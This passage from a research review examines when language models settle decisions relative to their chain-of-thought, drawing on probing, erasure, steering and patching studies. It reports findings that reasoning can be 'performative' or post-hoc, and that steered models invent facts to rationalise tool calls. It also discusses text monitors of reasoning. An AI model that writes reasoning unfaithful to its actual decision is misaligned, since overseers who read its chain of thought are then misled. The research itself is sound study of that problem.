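Later layers can also rebuild information that was erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. When they erased it from a later layer, the drop was 17 to 46 points. If later layers rebuild the property, unchanged behaviour after the erasure doesn't show that the model can do without it.

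INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear predictor can read, so a nonlinear predictor could still recover the information. In the second tiny network, the two centroids already coincide, so LEACE wouldn't change the hidden states or the behaviour, even though those states fully determine the decision.

Erasing a property at every layer makes it harder for the model to recover it. *LEACE* does this in order, fitting each eraser to states that have already passed through the earlier ones, because erasers fitted to the original model may no longer match. The experiment erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured the model's prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency.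 However, the side effects of erasing at every layer add up, and the method can't show which layer mattered.

After any null result, it helps to train new probes on the later layers of the altered run. If they can read the original decision again, the model has recovered it and the test was uninformative. If they can't, the researcher can replace the whole hidden state at that position with one from a run with the opposite outcome. If the output then changes, the position matters, and the original intervention may have missed the form in which the model stores the decision. If the output still doesn't change, the researcher can patch several positions at once to test the remaining possibility, that the model keeps a copy of the decision elsewhere.

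## Dating a decision in a model that reasons in text

When a model replies straight away, a decision about the reply has to form somewhere between its first layer and its last. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. They run through all their layers again for every token of that text, and the decision can form during any of these runs. A researcher therefore has to locate it by both layer and position in the text.

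Unlike the step from one layer to the next, the step from one token to the next often involves a partly random choice, and the model reads the chosen token in its next run. If a random choice between "So" and "Wait" can send the reasoning towards a different answer, no probe on an earlier state can predict the answer perfectly. The outcome also becomes easier to predict from the text alone as the reasoning continues. Once a model has written that it should check the weather, a probe can predict a tool call just by detecting those words.

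Some researchers have decoded the final outcome from hidden states recorded before the reasoning starts, and conclude that models often decide before they reason. Others could decode the answer only when the model was about to write it.

### Tool calls before the first word of reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate linear probes at nine positions, from just before the first token of reasoning to the first token after it. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, another small reasoning model, the probes' AUROC starts above 0.90, dips at about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, and then rises close to 1 by the end.

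They attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it could also come from the choice of token positions. Just before the reasoning, every example ends with the same formatting. Five percent of the way in, one example is at the 8th token of a 158-token chain and another is at the 53rd token of a 1,062-token chain. The probe then has to detect the decision from the hidden states of unrelated words, which would be harder even if the reasoning introduced no uncertainty.

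The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at its end more than 80 percent of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. When the two predictions differed, either the early probe misread a settled decision or the reasoning changed the decision, and the scores don't show which.

The methods and results don't include a text-only baseline. The team assembled its second benchmark, BFCL, from one set of requests that the available tools can fulfil and another that they can't. A text classifier might predict many of the tool calls by recognising which set a request came from, or by checking whether the request and the tool descriptions share any words. We therefore don't know how much of the AUROC reflects a decision rather than the wording of the prompt.

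The steering results don't have this problem. The table shows the share of 100 held-out decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The unrelated true-or-false direction flipped no decisions, but the pushes along the tool-call direction were very large. The team multiplied the difference between the average direct-answer state and the average tool-call state by 12, and by 30 for GLM on BFCL. A factor of 1 would move the first average to the second. In models that reasoned first, a factor of 4 flipped only 3 to 16 percent of decisions where the team tried it. Gong and colleagues flipped every decision in their matched requests with a factor of 1 at a single position,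 though their model didn't reason first.

The push also continued while the model wrote, and a comparison within the study suggests that much of its effect came through the reasoning. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering When2Call requests, the strongest push suppressed 49 percent of calls and induced 62 percent, compared with 18 and 29 percent when it answered without reasoning. We would expect the reasoning to matter less if the model had made a final decision before it began.

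Flipped examples also had longer reasoning chains before steering than examples that did not flip. This was true in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though the difference was very small in one. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, examples where steering induced a call had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning, compared with 158 for those where it did not. Long reasoning is a plausible sign of a difficult case, so steering may mostly have changed decisions that weren't settled.

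Esakkiraja and colleagues also used two other language models as judges to compare the reasoning before and after steering. The judges agreed on the label for 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classed 53 as inventing facts or intentions to support the call, and 5 as acknowledging a constraint and then dismissing it, as in the baby Shark example. The team calls this rationalisation of a decision already made. But the invented reasons come before the call in the text, so they may have led the model to make it.

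### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These instruction-tuned models have no special training in reasoning, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism, and the team randomised which answer was option A. They then built a difference-in-means direction from the hidden states at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would eventually answer yes or no.

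They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning, in one test with an ellipsis and in another with a subtly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed, no reasoning | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
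| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The readout for anachronisms predicts the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Gemma 2 2B answered 77 percent of these questions correctly, so a readout of the correct answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.77 against the model's answers, assuming similar error rates for both answers. The actual AUROC was 0.997. The models also chose their words partly at random, so a score this high means that the particular chain of thought they wrote rarely changed the answer. Readouts were weakest for logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped the larger models most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer to this task while reasoning.

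The answer to an anachronism question was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning, but misleading reasoning still changed more than half of these answers in every model. Cox and colleagues say the model forms its answer early but holds it "defeasibly", meaning it can give the answer up when the text points the other way.

To test whether the difference-in-means direction affects the answer, they added multiples of it to the hidden states. As a baseline, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, drawing a new one for each example. The difference-in-means direction always flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The gap was clearest in the two largest models, which random vectors disturbed less. In the smaller models, the baseline flip rate was far from zero and tended to level off around 50 percent, as we would expect if a damaged model guesses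 between two answers.

This intervention began after the last prompt token and continued to the end of the reply, so it never changed the state that the probe had read. It also covered the tokens where the model states its answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from directly biasing those tokens. They suggest stopping the intervention before the final-answer phrase as a further test.

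Steering can change a model's conclusion without changing its written reasoning. Some steered models reasoned correctly and then gave a conclusion that contradicted their reasoning. One wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. But a direct bias on the answer tokens would also produce such contradictions, so they don't show that the model normally decides before reasoning. In a sample of 200 flipped replies, an automatic judge classed 40 as this kind of contradiction, 47 as coherent arguments from false premises, and 108, more than half, as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow.

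The results were also weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. AUROC before the reasoning exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than the random baseline, even for anachronisms. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool calls well in the same model before it reasoned, but didn't try to steer it.

### Stopping the reasoning early

In a third study, *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require several steps.

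Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at this task. Few tokens in a long chain are likely to carry the final answer, and a probe that has to work at any position can't know which ones do. The team used attention probes instead, which learn how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form, such a probe learns a vector q and computes

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

for each token t so far. It then applies a linear classifier to the weighted average Σ a_t h_t. This lets the probe pick out an informative sentence from earlier in the chain. A high score at token 200 therefore means that the answer was readable somewhere in the first 200 tokens, not necessarily at token 200.

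Boppana and colleagues compared these probes with two other methods. One cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer immediately. The other uses a separate language model, the monitor, to judge whether the reasoning so far has reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

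They summarise this as the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the two benchmarks, with 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after the answer is readable.

The monitor could reply "N/A", an option the team included to discourage it from working out the answer itself, so it isn't a text-only baseline. A reader who knew the subject could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question from the question alone, because both would be right. The gap shows that an answer was available before the text stated it, but not that the model had ruled out the alternatives.

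Forced answers are better evidence because they show what answer the model would give if it had to stop reasoning. Stopping the reasoning and forcing an answer once the probe was confident enough also saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. That is enough for a developer who wants to use fewer tokens, but finding out when the model decided requires knowing whether it would have kept the same answer whatever it went on to write.

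Some of the reasoning did seem to reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in replies where the probe's prediction changed substantially. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether they happened at the same time as those changes.

### The final answer or the next name?

A model that compares several candidates has to write their names, and just before it writes one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe could therefore appear to find the final answer when it has only found the next word. To distinguish the two, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, train the same kind of reader on two labels at the same position: the candidate the model is about to mention and its final answer.

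Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses artificial puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role in the prompt, so the prompt's surface features don't identify the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles. For each correct solution, the team took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only if it hadn't yet named the right one. At these positions the two labels, the candidate about to be named and the correct answer, always differ. The small reader, with 20,480 weights, scored each candidate by comparing the hidden state with the model's own representation of that candidate.

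The two labels need different chance levels. With K candidates, guessing the final answer is right 1/K of the time, which averages 0.186 here. The next mention is never the right answer, so a reader that had only learned to avoid the right answer could reach 1/(K − 1), or 0.234 on average. Han and colleagues use this stricter level for the next mention and define the emission gap as

gap = (accuracy on the next mention − 0.234) − (accuracy on the final answer − 0.186)

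The reader identified the next mention 96.6 percent of the time and the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, with a gap of 0.696. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 86.7 and 24.0 percent, with a gap of 0.575. Even the small excess for the final answer in Qwen need not mean that the reader detected that answer, since a reader that identified the next mention and chose at random among the other candidates would score about 23.4 percent on the final answer.

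The timing of the final-answer readout fits the same explanation. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the reader identified it 18.2 percent of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3 percent four tokens before the answer and 85.7 percent one token before, then fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after. If a researcher had recorded only the state just before the answer, the high score would have looked like evidence of a decision.

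To check that their reader could detect a final-answer signal, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's representation to the hidden states. In Qwen, this raised accuracy from 22.1 percent to 24.9 percent at about a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7 percent at a tenth, and 97.5 percent at full strength. The reader could therefore detect the added signal, but it could have missed one in another direction. The same check was less reassuring for a public set of logic puzzles, where the reader missed a signal at a tenth of full strength. On those puzzles it scored 70.5 percent on the next mention and 16.6 percent on the final answer, but some positions came after the model had already named the answer.

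DecisionDepth requires several steps, and Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance when it had to answer without reasoning. The model may not have worked out the answer yet when it named its first wrong candidate, so these results don't show that it was hiding a decision.

### The order reverses

Han and colleagues then fixed the rules for a further test, using ordinary MMLU questions and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. Their attention probe was like that of Boppana and colleagues, and they included every position where the next option letter to appear within 64 tokens differed from the final answer. For each label, they compared the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common letter. At layer 22, the probe beat this baseline by 23.0 points for the next letter and 62.8 points for the final answer, the opposite of the result on the puzzles.

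Part of that difference comes from the labels. The final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next letter keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict. But the final-answer signal was real. It was already 40.2 points above the baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent of the time, so it was following the model's answer rather than the correct one.

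The team repeated this with Qwen3.5-4B, the model from the puzzle experiment. At layer 19, the final answer was again ahead, by 35.6 points. Either order can therefore occur in the same model, which suggests that the difference between models isn't the main cause. However, this second run was exploratory because some probes had failed the checks meant to determine whether to proceed with it.

To separate the remaining factors, the team tried applying the MMLU procedure to the puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 probes for the next mention reduced their training loss, so the team stopped there. In Qwen3-8B, one such probe at each layer finished with a higher loss than it started with, and the team computed no accuracies. Simpler methods had easily decoded the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B, so the probes on that model failed even though the information was present.

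The interventions were largely inconclusive. Han and colleagues tried to steer the model along the direction that most increased the reader's preference for another candidate. They first checked the method just before the final answer, where it should have worked, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the method.

In an exploratory test on the puzzles, the researchers replaced the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without any replacement, as we would expect if naming a candidate doesn't mean choosing it. But the model could also reread the puzzle and recover, and the researchers hadn't decided in advance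 how small an effect would count as none.

### Dating each step of a calculation

Researchers can use arithmetic problems to date several intermediate results in one chain. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the models wrote out the steps, including "B = 5" and "A = 6". The team trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and token, and dated a value to the first token where any layer's probe exceeded 90 percent accuracy.

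In the April 2025 version of the paper, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to work out B before it started writing. The probes predicted B with 99.7 percent accuracy while the model was still processing the problem, compared with 54.7 percent for A, which takes two steps. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve single-step parts before the chain of thought and multi-step parts during it.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the version published in March 2026, reaches a different conclusion, as its title suggests. Its training and test problems share no arithmetic expressions, such as "1 + 2". The table compares the two versions' best accuracy before the chain begins.

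| Value, Qwen2.5-7B | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Given directly, as in B = 2 | 100% | 100% |
| One step, as in B = 2 + 3 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| Two steps, as in A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 3 | 54.7% | 17.9% |

The drop is most likely due to memorisation. All the values are single digits, so there are only 110 possible sums and differences, and each would appear about 90 times on average across 10,000 training problems. A probe could learn that states for "2 + 3" go with 5 even if the model had only read the digits and not added them. The new split prevents this, just as keeping all questions about one person on the same side of a split prevents a probe from memorising people.

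The results from the stricter split don't rule out early computation. A score of 50.5 percent for B is well above chance, and a probe trained on fewer expressions may fail to generalise to a value that is present. For A, however, five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8 percent, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common value. In the published version, the probes for B pass 90 percent around the step where the model writes "B = 5". Kudo and colleagues note that accuracy rises a few tokens before a value appears in the text. Han and colleagues' results suggest that some of this rise may reflect the digit the model is about to write.

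The patching results in the two versions agree more than their conclusions do. In the earlier version, the team replaced the states near the end of B's equation with states from a problem in which B had a different value. The final answer changed to match the other problem every time the model then wrote its own chain, but never when the team made it keep the original chain. The early states therefore affected the answer only through the text. They may have carried a digit from the equation rather than the value of B, since the two problems in the team's example differ by one digit. In the published version, changing states in the problem statement after the chain was complete didn't affect the final answer, but changing states in the chain did, especially towards its end.

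### Moving a state from the chain into a direct answer

A hidden state from the chain can also be enough to produce an answer without the rest of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested this on 25 reasoning tasks by copying states from the chain into a run that had to answer directly. Linear probes distinguished the states that led to the correct answer from those that didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model.

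For each question, they then computed a direction by subtracting half the average of its unsuccessful states from the average of its successful ones. Before the model began its direct answer, they rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point in this direction.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| With chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, direction for that question | 85% | 86% |
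| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated runs wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with about 200 for the chains. But the researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction, so the method can't be used on a question whose answer is unknown. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful states are the ones that make the model say yes, and a direction built from them may do little more than push the model toward saying yes. The failure of the average direction fits this explanation. The 85 percent accuracy doesn't mean that the model had solved 85 percent of the questions internally.

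These results also concern the correct answer, which isn't always the one the model gives. Some successful states come from chains that end in a wrong answer. Such a state can produce the right answer in one context while the model goes on to give a different answer in another, so it doesn't contain the decision the model ended up making.

### Task, position and reader

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they rarely looked for the same thing in the same place.

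| Study | Task | Position | Reader | Final outcome readable early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool or not | Before the reasoning | Linear probe | Yes |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Before the reasoning | Difference in means | Yes, but weakly for logic |
| Boppana and colleagues | Multiple choice | Throughout | Attention probe | Yes for recall, not for harder science |
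| Han and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Before a wrong candidate's name | Small bilinear reader | No |
| Han and colleagues | MMLU | Wherever a different option comes next | Attention probe | Yes |
| Kudo and colleagues, 2026 | Arithmetic | Every token | Linear probe | No |

The task is the best-supported explanation for differences in when the outcome becomes readable, because two studies varied it while keeping the readout method and positions the same. The answer was harder to read early for logical deduction than for anachronisms, and for GPQA-Diamond than for MMLU-Redux. The outcome tends to be readable before the reasoning when a model can recall an answer or recognise a familiar kind of request, and later when it has to combine several facts.

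Results also depend on the token position and the type of reader. On the puzzles, moving the same kind of reader by fifteen tokens raised its accuracy from chance to 85.7 percent. In the two large models, linear probes on single tokens failed where attention probes succeeded. Han and colleagues also tried a reader limited to 64 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the chain, it scored 29.4 percent, hardly better than the 26.7 percent from guessing the most common letter. The low score could be due to the short window, the smaller model or both.

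The next-word explanation works much better for high scores near the end of a chain than for early ones. It can't explain the readouts that Esakkiraja and colleagues took just before a reasoning model starts its chain, because the next token there is an opening word, not a tool call. For the early readouts, the prompt itself is a more serious alternative explanation, but none of the three studies that argue for early answers reports a simple classifier trained on the prompt's text.

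### Why a predictable outcome isn't a commitment

A model has committed to an outcome if the reasoning it could still write wouldn't change it. A probe can predict the outcome well without this being true. Suppose two outcomes are equally common, and the prompt settles most decisions, but a share q of them depends on a coin flip during the reasoning. A perfect probe would rank the coin-flip cases between the other two groups. It would order a random pair correctly unless both cases were coin flips, and would then be right half the time, so

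AUROC = 1 − q²/2

If the reasoning decides a fifth of the cases (q = 0.2), the AUROC is still 0.98. An AUROC of 0.95 allows q to be as high as 0.32. At its best threshold, a probe with that AUROC and q would be right 84 percent of the time, consistent with the agreement of over 80 percent that Esakkiraja and colleagues report. The tool-call results could therefore come from a slightly inaccurate probe on a model that settles nearly all its decisions before reasoning, or from a model that leaves almost a third of them open.

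By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.997 on the anachronism questions limits coin flips to about 8 percent. Yet misleading reasoning still changed most of the answers in those models, so even a nearly certain outcome can depend on what the model goes on to write. The outcome is predictable because the model usually writes reasoning that agrees with its early tendency.

A more direct way to date a commitment is to cut the chain at several points, let the model continue many times from each, and record how often the outcome changes. This takes a lot of compute for large models with long chains, and each point needs a fair number of continuations. If 20 continuations all end in a tool call, the true chance of a different outcome could still be as high as 14 percent. The researcher can compare the point where the outcomes stop changing with the point where a probe predicts the outcome with high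 confidence. If the high-confidence prediction comes first, the probe has detected a tendency that the reasoning could still reverse.

The researcher also has to change the early hidden state alone, because resampling doesn't show whether that state is responsible. For a tool call, this means patching the last prompt token with a state from a request that leads to the opposite action, and patching no later tokens. The researcher does this twice, once letting the model write new reasoning and once keeping the original reasoning fixed. If the action changes only when the model writes new reasoning, the early state affects the action through the text, as it did in the arithmetic problems. If the action also changes when the original reasoning is kept, the early state can affect it without going through the text. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues ran both tests.
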